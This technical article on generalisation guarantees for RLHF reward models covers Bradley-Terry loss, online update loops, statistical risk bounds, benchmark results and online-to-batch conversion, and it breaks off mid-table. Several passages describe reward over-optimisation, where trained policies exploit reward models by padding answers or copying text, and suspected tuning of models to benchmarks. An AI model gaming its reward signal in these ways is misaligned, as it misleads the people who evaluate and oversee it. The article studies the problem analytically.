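# Generalisation guarantees for reward models trained by online updates from human feedback

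## Reward models, online updates and three meanings of generalisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily specify. A person picks the better of two outputs from the system. Developers gather many thousands of such choices, train a neural network called a reward model to predict them, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The system being trained is called the policy, which for a language model is a probability distribution over responses, given a prompt.

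As the policy changes, its outputs change too, so developers often collect new comparisons of those outputs and retrain the reward model. At least one argument for the safety of advanced AI depends on a reward model fitted to earlier outputs also predicting people's choices about later ones. This is a question of generalisation, but the word has several meanings here, and a guarantee in one sense may not hold in another.

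### Comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model and the log loss

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response a person preferred. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought learning from such comparisons to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. They chose comparisons over numerical ratings mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

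A reward model does produce a score, one number for each response, so something has to connect scores to choices. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has reward 1.2 and B has reward 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability that the person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a conversion rate at which a reward difference of 0.8 equals about 139 Elo points.

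The usual measure of error in training is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17 nats. A model that gave every comparison even odds would always have a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. Surprising labels also move the model more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward difference has size 0.31 when the person picks A and 0.69 when they pick B.

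Only differences in reward affect the prediction. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same prediction as any other pair that differs by 0.8, so developers have to fix the zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Accuracy discards more information than the log loss does. It counts a comparison as correct whenever the preferred response has the higher score, whether the margin is 0.8 or 0.001.

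The formula assumes that the chance of a human rater making a mistake approaches zero as the gap in quality grows, which is not obviously true. Christiano and colleagues thought that raters make some errors at a constant rate, so they assumed that one label in ten was random. This correction lowers the 0.69 in the example to 0.67.

### The update loop

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, set out the standard loop. Starting from the data, one round goes like this:

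1. The current policy produces pairs of responses to a sample of prompts. People compare them, and the new comparisons join the dataset.
2. Developers fit the reward model to the dataset by minimising the log loss.
3. Developers update the policy to raise its expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model (usually the policy as it stood before any RLHF). The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

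The next round begins with the updated policy, so step 3 determines what people will see in step 1. The ideal update has an exact form, given in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026). The new policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. If the reference model produced the two responses above equally often, the new policy favours A by about 2.2 to 1 with β = 1, and by about 55 to 1 with β = 0.2. At β = 0.2, people will hardly ever see B again, and if its low score was a mistake, there will be few new comparisons to correct it.

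Developers run the loop at very different speeds. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared three of them at Google DeepMind:

- *Training once.* The initial policy generates all the responses. The reward model learns from the resulting comparisons and then stays frozen while the policy trains against it.
- *Retraining in rounds.* After every 400 batches of 64 prompts (25,600 comparisons), both models go back to their initial weights and train again on everything collected so far. The new policy then generates the next 400 batches.
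- *Updating after every small batch.* After each batch of 64 comparisons, both models take a small step from where they were.

In the first of these, as Kang notes, the fitted model has no influence on the data. In the other two it does.

The literature uses "online" for both retraining in rounds and updating after small batches. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, called their weekly schedule "online" but acknowledged that this was not the conventional sense, since they trained a new model each time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) also uses the word for a reward model that was rebuilt 19 times during one policy's training. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes "iterative" RLHF, which has large batches and few updates, from the "sequential" setting, in which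 the policy changes after every comparison. This distinction matters because a bound for a learner that updates after each label does not automatically cover a system that updates once a month.

Reward models are retrained during a run because a model trained only on early comparisons can fail as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues tried training the reward model only on comparisons from the start of a run. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy had reached situations where the missing part mattered. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the same concern with chat models. Reward model accuracy can degrade quickly on a new policy's outputs, so Meta's developers gathered comparisons on the latest version of the policy before each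 new round of tuning.

### Risk, and three questions about it

The risk of a model is its expected loss on new data from a stated distribution. For a reward model, that means the average log loss over an endless supply of fresh comparisons:

Risk(r) = E[−ln P(the label that occurs)], with P computed from r by the Bradley-Terry formula

The risk is an expectation over prompts, pairs of responses and labels, so its value depends on where the prompts come from, which policy writes the responses and who labels them. Changing only the mix of response pairs can change the same model's risk substantially. For example, the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which they had called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs in which they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

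Risk generally cannot reach zero either. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time, the best possible model predicts 0.69, but it still loses 0.62 nats on average and gets 31% of the labels wrong. Theorists therefore often work with excess risk, which is the risk of the trained model minus the risk of the best model in its class on the same distribution.

With the distribution left open, "does the reward model generalise?" can mean at least three things.

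Generalisation can mean accuracy on new comparisons from the training distribution. A held-out test set measures this. For Llama 2, for example, Meta's developers set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The prompt distribution, policy and labellers stay the same, and only the examples are new.

Generalisation can mean next-batch accuracy, the reward model's accuracy on the comparisons collected between its last update and the next. By then the policy has changed, partly because of the reward model's scores. The prompts may have changed too, as users find new things to ask.

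Generalisation can also mean accuracy on the outputs of a policy trained against the reward model. Training moves the policy towards responses that score highly, including both good responses and ones the reward model overrates. Enough of this training leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true reward falls.

The next batch is nearly a sample of the trained policy's outputs when updates are tiny and every response comes from the current policy. In practice, the batch and the policy's outputs differ. For Llama 2, the two responses in each comparison came from different model variants. Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots of their policy at once, partly to keep the data diverse. After the last round, the finished policy goes to its users with no further batch to check it. A system trained only once has no next batch, but its policy still trains against the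 frozen reward model.

An invented example shows how much accuracy can differ across the three meanings. Suppose a reward model always scores the longer answer higher, and its weights stay fixed throughout. People prefer the longer answer in 75% of pairs from the initial policy, so the reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs from that policy is 75%. After a modest policy update, most answers are long, differences in length are only weakly related to quality, and accuracy on the next batch is 58%. Developers then train the policy against the same reward model for much longer. The policy now pads every answer, people prefer the less padded answer in 70% of pairs, and the reward model's accuracy is 30%, well below chance.

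Real systems show parts of this pattern. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a social chat system that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the labels in that day's batch of static conversations, but with only 57.2% in the 18 October batch. Its successor, which had the October data, reached 72.1% on that batch, which suggests the new comparisons were different and not simply harder.

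The same system provides less direct evidence of the reward model's accuracy on a trained policy's outputs. Version 12 of the chat model won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic according to the reward model, above the usual 50% to 65%, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in a live test. Although Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model, these figures do not measure the reward model's accuracy, because engagement is not a preference label. Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the outputs of heavily optimised policies and found the same reversal as in the invented example, with their reward model's scores becoming anti-correlated with human preferences.

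Some loss of accuracy is expected even when nothing has gone wrong. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on held-out comparisons from three successive sources, and its accuracy was 74%, 70% and 67%, although its training data included all three. The later policies wrote better responses, and two good responses are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one.

### Agreement with labels

All these accuracies measure how often the reward model ranks two responses the same way a person did, not whether the person was right.

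People often disagree about such comparisons. The labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless difference of taste, but some is error, and systematic error is the worse problem. The same crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links, so a reward model that generalised perfectly from their comparisons, in every sense above, would have learned to reward broken links.

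Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to summarise text, but the policies copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers rated the results very highly, possibly because some of them used copying as a quick check of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues warned that high ratings from the labellers who supplied the training data show that the model fits those labellers, not that their judgements capture what matters. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training and monitoring their labellers closely. Agreement between labellers and researchers reached 77%, slightly above the 73% among the researchers themselves. This improvement came from better data collection and could not have come from a theorem about generalisation.

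Experiments with simulated labels avoid the problem. Asghari and colleagues took their labels from a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, so the larger model's scores defined what counted as correct. This setup tests generalisation cleanly but leaves out the quality of human judgement.

The remaining question is about prediction, taking the labels as given. Online learning theory provides bounds for learners that update as data arrive. Most of these bounds are on prediction regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. It is unclear which of them still hold when the learner is a neural network whose data depend on its own past outputs.

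## Reward models trained once: risk bounds and measured accuracy

In the simplest case, developers fit the reward model once, with no online updates, to n comparisons drawn independently from one distribution of prompts, responses and labellers. The standard theorems of statistical learning theory apply directly, because they concern accuracy on new comparisons from the training distribution. But they give almost no usable guarantee for a large network, though its measured accuracy is often high.

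### Counting the possible models

Suppose the loss is 1 when a model ranks a pair wrongly and 0 otherwise, so that risk is simply the error rate on new comparisons. For a model fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality (a theorem about averages of independent, bounded quantities) limits the chance that the error rate on n comparisons is too optimistic by ε or more:

P(risk − measured error ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

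With ε = 0.1, 150 comparisons reduce this chance to 5%. Held-out tests work because the test comparisons play no part in choosing the model. Meta's test sets of 1,000 comparisons for Llama 2 were large enough to measure error to within about 4 percentage points.

Error on the training data is less trustworthy. Training searches a huge class of models for one that fits these particular comparisons, and some models will fit them by luck. The usual remedy is to allow for every model at once. If the class contains N models, the chance that at least one of them looks too good by ε is at most N exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

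risk − training error ≤ √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The bound holds for all N models simultaneously, so it covers the trained model regardless of how developers found it. It does not require a convex loss or realisability, the assumption that the true reward function belongs to the class.

For large networks, N is so large that the bound requires an impractical number of comparisons. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln N is about 1.1 × 10^10. Bounding the gap at 0.1 then requires 1.1 × 10^10 / (2 × 0.01), or roughly 5.5 × 10^11 comparisons, which is more than sixty from every person alive. A gap of 0.05 would take four times as many. The confidence level hardly matters, since ln(1/δ) is only about 3 when δ is 5%.

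Real datasets are far smaller. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists one of the larger ones, which has 40 million pairs. It would give a gap of about 12, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it is no better than the trivial value, which is an error rate of 0.5 for ranking pairs, the same as a coin flip, and 0.69 nats for the log loss.

The log loss also requires reward differences to be bounded, because a confident wrong prediction can otherwise make the loss arbitrarily large. If reward differences never exceed 5, the loss stays below about 5.01, and the gap in the bound is multiplied by that factor.

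A model can generalise well even when its bound is vacuous. The calculation gives every possible parameter setting equal weight, but training from a pretrained network reaches only a tiny, unusual subset of them. Researchers try to tighten the bound by replacing ln N with a smaller term.

### Replacing the parameter count

One replacement, the Rademacher complexity, measures how flexible the class is on actual data. Each comparison gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is how closely the best-matching model's reward differences fit those signs, averaged over random draws of the signs. It stays high for a class that can fit any pattern of signs, and shrinks as n grows for a more rigid class.

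Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this quantity to bound a reward model's excess risk in log loss. Their main theorem allows for reweighted training data. With every weight equal to one, it becomes

excess risk ≤ 4 × (Rademacher complexity) + C √[2 ln(2/δ) / n]

where C is the largest possible loss. The theorem assumes independent comparisons, a bounded loss and a model that exactly minimises the training loss. Like the finite-class bound, it does not assume realisability.

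This bound can give a useful number for a simple model. Suppose developers freeze a language model, train only a linear layer on its embeddings (the vectors that represent a prompt and response), and limit the layer's weights so that no reward difference can exceed 5. The textbook complexity of this class is at most 5/√n. With n = 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the excess risk is at most 0.063 + 0.043, or about 0.11 nats.

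However, developers usually train the whole network, which makes the complexity term a problem. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that Rademacher bounds grow with the number of parameters and are often trivial for modern language models. Versions based on the size of the weights tend to be trivial too, because practical networks have large weights.

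PAC-Bayes bounds take a different approach, by favouring some models in advance. The theorist chooses a prior, a probability distribution over models, before seeing the data. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) states the standard form for reward models, with independent data and a loss between 0 and 1:

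average risk − average training error ≤ √[(KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the prior is uniform over N models and the posterior picks a single one, KL equals ln N and the bound is nearly the same as the finite-class bound. The bound is tighter when the prior already puts substantial probability near the trained model.

A bound of this type need not be useful, as the one in VRM (Variational Reward Modeling) shows. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, train a reward model that infers weights over objectives such as safety and helpfulness from the prompt, and semantic features from each response. Both take the form of probability distributions. Their bound on the gap is

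√[(D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)]

where D is the divergence of these distributions from fixed priors, added up over all n training comparisons. D therefore tends to grow in proportion to n, and the gap need not shrink as data accumulate.

This bound can never guarantee better accuracy than a coin flip. Let k be the average divergence per comparison. If the weights and features came from the priors, they would contain no information about the responses, and the model would be wrong at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of k can change the probability of an error by at most √(k/2), so the training error is at least 0.5 − √(k/2). The bound adds a gap to the training error, and because this gap is always larger than √(k/2), the total is more than 0.5. Even if Liu and colleagues are right that their bound is tighter than the one for an ordinary reward model, the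 case for their method has to rest on its experimental results.

### Using the structure of the data

The bounds so far ignore which responses people compared. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, account for this with a graph they call an induced Bayesian network, whose nodes are the possible responses to a prompt. Some edges join responses that people compared, and others join responses whose rewards are correlated because the pretrained network represents them similarly. Following a path of edges between any two responses gives an estimate of their reward difference, and the variance of this estimate measures its uncertainty.

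How fast the uncertainty falls with the number of comparisons, n, depends on how the responses cluster. Suppose we divide them into M clusters. If the average uncertainty within a cluster shrinks as M^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, then in one regime the overall uncertainty falls as n^(−α), apart from logarithmic factors. If the average shrinks only as (log M)^(−α), the overall uncertainty falls as (log n)^(−α). In this slower case, with α = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would only halve the overall uncertainty.

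According to the theory, when tasks are diverse and labels are few, it is also better to collect responses that branch from shared openings, like a tree, than responses written independently. Qiu and colleagues tested this on dialogue, summarisation and school mathematics, with about 20,000 comparisons per task. Policies trained with the tree-based reward models won 65% of the time on average against policies trained with ordinary ones. GPT-4 both labelled the comparisons and judged the results, so the experiment does not show that people would agree.

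A win rate does not test the predicted rates either. The theory makes the strong assumption that a trained network is roughly equivalent to an ideal reasoner on the graph. It bounds the variance of reward estimates, not the error rate on comparisons, and it gives only orders of growth, so the bound cannot be compared numerically with the trivial value.

### Convergence rates for deep Bradley-Terry models

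Other research assumes that the true reward is a smooth function and studies how fast a neural network can learn it. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) start from the fact that RLHF applies the Bradley-Terry model with far fewer comparisons per item than a chatbot league table does. One such table ranks 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot takes part in over 26,000, whereas each response in reward modelling typically appears in only one. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to infer scores from features that responses share.

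Sun and colleagues take those features to be fixed embeddings with d dimensions and fit a feed-forward network on top. They assume that the true reward depends only on the embedding, that the resulting preference probabilities are smooth, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Their bound on the excess log loss, with very large values capped, is proportional to log²n times

n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

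Here β measures smoothness, α is a regularity constant and d is the dimension. The larger d is, the more slowly this factor shrinks as data is added. With ten dimensions and α = β = 1, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the factor takes 64 times as much data. With 4,096 dimensions, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the exponent is −1/2,049. Halving the factor then takes 2^2,049 times as much data, and 550 billion comparisons would reduce it by only about 1%.

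Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the true reward lost by always choosing the response that the model scores highest, a measure closer to what developers want. They assume a smooth true reward, a fixed set of possible responses and a network that exactly maximises the likelihood, and show that the squared error in the rewards then falls as n^(−β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithmic factors.

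The lost reward is then at most proportional to that error raised to a power between 1/3 and 1. The power is near 1/3 if people often prefer the best response only slightly, and near 1 if they very rarely do. With d = 10 and β = 1, halving the bound on lost reward takes 4,096 times as much data when the power is 1 and about 70 billion times as much when it is 1/3.

The bound from Luo and colleagues also requires enough comparisons to link all the responses together. If each response appears in just one comparison, as is usual for language models, the bound becomes infinite. Their simulations had only two possible responses per prompt and 16,384 training comparisons. The loss of reward fell as networks grew, then rose again once they became too large for the data. Ambiguous labels increased the loss.

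These results show that a neural Bradley-Terry model can converge to the true reward, up to an added constant, given enough of the right data. They contain unspecified constants, so they do not give a numerical guarantee for any particular reward model.

### Bounds that beat the trivial value

In July 2026 Zhu and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is a related problem in which a program, such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests, supplies the reward.

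Their theorem resembles the finite-class bound, but it replaces ln N with the compressed size of the changes that training made to the model. With n training prompts, k sampled answers to each and a compressed size of S bits, accuracy on new prompts is at least the training accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k) √[(S ln 2 + 2 ln S + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

Sampling the answers adds a second source of randomness. Zhu and colleagues write each answer as a fixed function of the prompt and independent noise, so they can treat the noise as part of the data.

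To make S small, they first train a model normally. They then train a second copy of the base model to imitate the first model while adjusting very few numbers, and round each of those numbers to one of five levels. The bound depends only on the compressed version, so the size of the first model does not weaken it. For a 4-billion-parameter model on four kinds of task, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. On three of the tasks, with between 439,000 and 505,000 examples each, allowing for new prompts lowered the guarantee by 7 to 8 points. By their formula, that implies an update of under 10,000 bits, compared with 16 billion bits for a billion 16-bit parameters.

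The same approach could in principle bound a reward model's error on new comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, a gap of 0.1 between the training error and the bound allows an update of about 2,900 bits, or 180 16-bit parameters. Nobody appears to have published such a bound, and it is unclear whether a reward model would stay accurate under that much compression. Noisy human labels also make a useful bound harder to get. If a reward model agrees with 70% of its training labels, a gap of 0.2 lowers the guaranteed agreement on new comparisons to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

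A more basic obstacle to applying the July 2026 results directly to reward models is that a reward model takes the policy's responses as input, so training the policy changes the distribution on which the reward model has to be accurate. With a good answer checker, the bound needs only the prompts to keep coming from the same distribution, because the checker is correct about whatever the policy writes, even if training changes the answers completely. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail under a change of distribution unless there are labelled examples from the new distribution. With such examples, the compression term disappears and the bound becomes an ordinary held-out test.

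### Label noise and new annotators

Most of the evidence that reward models generalise comes from measurement, because the theory provides so little. Human labels complicate these measurements by limiting the accuracy that any model can reach.

Suppose annotators mislabel pairs at random with probability ε, and the model ranks a fraction a of pairs correctly. Its measured accuracy is then a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites concerns that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, are noise. If ε is 0.25, a perfect model would score 75%, and a model that scored 70% would be ranking 90% of pairs correctly.

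Training can still succeed despite random errors of this kind. Im and Li prove that the error rate on clean comparisons can stay close to zero as long as ε is below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). Their result covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and it assumes that the embeddings form two well-separated clusters, each with a fixed preferred answer. When the clusters overlap, the amount of data needed to withstand the noise grows sharply.

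More data does not correct errors that annotators share, such as the Anthropic crowdworkers' preference for broken links. Learning such an error raises a reward model's measured accuracy.

Testing a reward model on new annotators shows whether it has learned more than the habits of the people who labelled its training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 InstructGPT paper, reports such a test. OpenAI split its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group. The first figure almost matches the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, so there was little room for improvement. But OpenAI had recruited and instructed all the labellers in much the same way, so the small drop is weak evidence about how well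 the models would predict other people's preferences.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

Benchmarks reduce label noise by using pairs in which one response is verifiably better. Their prompts and responses come from different sources than the reward model's training data, so the distribution also differs. A good score is therefore evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, which the bounds above do not cover.

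*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the responses come from 20 models and some human writers. In five areas the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The sixth area tests whether it treats equally good answers alike, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow.

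The best model in their tests, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall. It reached 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". *Skill-RM*, a comparison from June 2026, still lists it as the best of the reward models that output a single score, with 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, two other tests of this kind. The gap between those two tests was much larger for a system that grades responses against written criteria, which scored 80.6% on RM-Bench and 44.4% on JudgeBench in the same comparison.

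Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from harder questions and from having four options instead of two. But Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions were less closely related for existing public models than for models they trained themselves. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

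Among the many reward models trained for this comparison, larger models did better, and eight of the eighteen best were trained for two passes over the data. Developers usually make only one pass to avoid overfitting. These results do not fit the simple view that more parameters and more training lead to overfitting.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests how far style can mislead a reward model. It pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varies the presentation of both. In easy pairs the correct response is also the longer or more elaborately formatted one, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the wrong response has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* gives these accuracies, in per cent:

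| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first model in the table loses 47 points between easy and hard pairs and ends up below chance, while the last loses only 4. Size does not explain the improvement, since the second model and the last two all have 8 billion parameters and the Nemotron model has 340 billion. Better training has reduced this weakness, but other changes of wording may still cause errors. Malik and colleagues cite ReWordBench, a 2025 test of altered inputs, as evidence that reward models can be surprisingly brittle.

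### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Developers want accurate reward models mostly because they want good policies. Accuracy predicts answer quality well when the reward model only has to choose among existing answers. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its chosen answers was 0.87. *RM-Bench* also found that more accurate reward models gave larger gains from best-of-N on mathematics and code.

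The relationship between a reward model's benchmark score and policy performance is much weaker when the policy trains against the reward model. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same initial policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The initial policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored around 60.

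Some reward models with high scores performed significantly worse when they and the policy were built from different base models, or when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between the scores of top models on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies they produced.

Best-of-16 selects from the initial policy's answers, while PPO can move the policy towards responses that neither the benchmark nor the training data cover. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of reward differences, which affects how much each response changes the policy during training. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of the top reward model on a leaderboard within their own set-up, rather than download the model itself.

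## From regret to risk when data are independent and losses convex

The bounds so far cover a model that developers fit once. Online learning theory covers a learner that updates after every data point, and its basic regret bounds make no assumption about where the data come from. A theorem called online-to-batch conversion turns them into bounds on risk, but again requires independent data. For a simple enough reward model, this gives a usable numerical bound.

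### The online game and prediction regret

The game lasts T steps. At step t, the learner has a model with parameters w_t. It receives a pair of responses, assigns a probability to each possible label, sees which response the person chose, and incurs a loss ℓ_t(w_t). For preference comparisons, ℓ_t is the log loss. The learner then updates its parameters to w_{t+1}.

The comparisons can arrive in any order and from any source, including an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm. Risk has no meaning here, because there is no distribution over which to take an expectation. Theorists measure prediction regret instead, which Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning*, define against the best fixed model in hindsight:

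R_T = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − min_u Σ ℓ_t(u)

If the learner's total loss over 1,000 comparisons is 640 nats and the best fixed model's would have been 600, the regret is 40 nats, or 0.04 per comparison. A useful bound on regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, T, so the regret per comparison shrinks towards zero. The learner's predictions may still be poor if every fixed model in the class is poor.

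Retraining from scratch on all the data collected to date means playing whichever model has the lowest total loss so far. This strategy fails on a simple sequence that Orabona (2019) gives in *Online Learning: A Modern Introduction Using Convex Optimization*. At each step the learner picks a number between −1 and 1, and after the first step the loss alternates between that number and its negative. The best choice on past data is then always the worst choice for the next step, so the learner loses about T over T steps, while always picking 0 would lose nothing.

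### The regret of online gradient descent

Smaller updates avoid this problem. Suppose the parameters must have norm at most B. Online gradient descent starts at w_1 = 0 and, after each step, moves a distance proportional to the gradient g_t of the loss it has just paid:

w_{t+1} = the nearest allowed point to w_t − η g_t

The proof tracks the squared distance to an arbitrary allowed model u. Moving to the nearest allowed point never increases this distance, so expanding the square gives

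‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η g_t·(w_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖²

A convex function lies above its tangents, so ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(u) is at most g_t·(w_t − u). If no gradient has norm above G, rearranging gives

ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ (‖w_t − u‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u‖²) / (2η) + ηG²/2

When we add this up over all T steps, the distances cancel except for the first and last. The first is at most B², and dropping the last only loosens the bound:

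R_T ≤ B²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With η = B/(G√T), each term equals BG√T/2, so the regret is at most BG√T. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, and the argument assumes nothing about the data except that the gradients are bounded. Orabona also proves that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for convex losses in general.

### Online-to-batch conversion

Suppose the comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, so that each model w has a risk F(w). Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile showed in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms* (2004) that low regret then implies low risk. Their argument needs no separate test set, because the learner is evaluated on each comparison before training on it.

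The model w_t depends only on the first t − 1 comparisons. Comparison t is therefore a fair test of it, and given everything that has happened so far, the expected value of ℓ_t(w_t) is F(w_t). The deviations F(w_t) − ℓ_t(w_t) are not independent of one another, but each has mean zero given the past. Their running total is therefore a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who adjusts the stakes in a fair game. The Hoeffding-Azuma inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such totals. If every loss lies between 0 and C, then with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

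average of F(w_t) ≤ average of ℓ_t(w_t) + C √[2 ln(2/δ) / T]

The definition of regret implies that the average of ℓ_t(w_t) is at most R_T/T plus the average loss of any fixed model u. Let u be the model in the class with the lowest risk. Since u does not depend on the sample, the ordinary Hoeffding inequality applies to its losses, and the average of those losses is at most F(u) + C √[ln(2/δ) / (2T)] with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

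What remains is to choose a single model. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the risk of the averaged parameters w̄ is no higher than the average of the risks. Putting the steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ,

F(w̄) − F(u) ≤ R_T/T + C √[2 ln(2/δ) / T] + C √[ln(2/δ) / (2T)]

The left side is the excess risk of w̄. The bound, with the regret of gradient descent inserted, rests on four premises:

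1. *Convex loss.* The loss is a convex function of the parameters. The regret proof uses this to compare the loss with its tangent, and Jensen's inequality uses it again.
2. *Bounded loss.* No single comparison can cost more than C, and no gradient can exceed G. Otherwise one extreme comparison could outweigh all the others.
3. *Independent draws from one distribution.* The next comparison has the same distribution whatever came before, including whatever the learner did. Without this, the loss on comparison t is not a fair test of w_t on the distribution that defines F.
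4. *Fixed comparator.* The learner competes with one model for the whole run, and that model does not depend on the sample. If people's preferences drift, the best fixed model may itself predict badly.

### A reward model that satisfies the premises

A frozen language model with a trained linear head can satisfy all four premises. The reward of a response with feature vector φ is w·φ. If x is the feature vector of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the log loss is ln(1 + exp(−w·x)), which is convex in w. The model is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

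Suppose each feature vector has norm 1 and the weights have norm at most B = 5. A difference between two feature vectors can have norm 2, so reward differences can reach 10, and the largest loss is C = ln(1 + e^10), or 10.00 nats. The gradient has the same norm as x multiplied by the probability given to the label that did not occur, so G = 2. With T = 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the three terms are:

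| Term | Calculation | Nats per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 5 × 2 / √100,000 | 0.032 |
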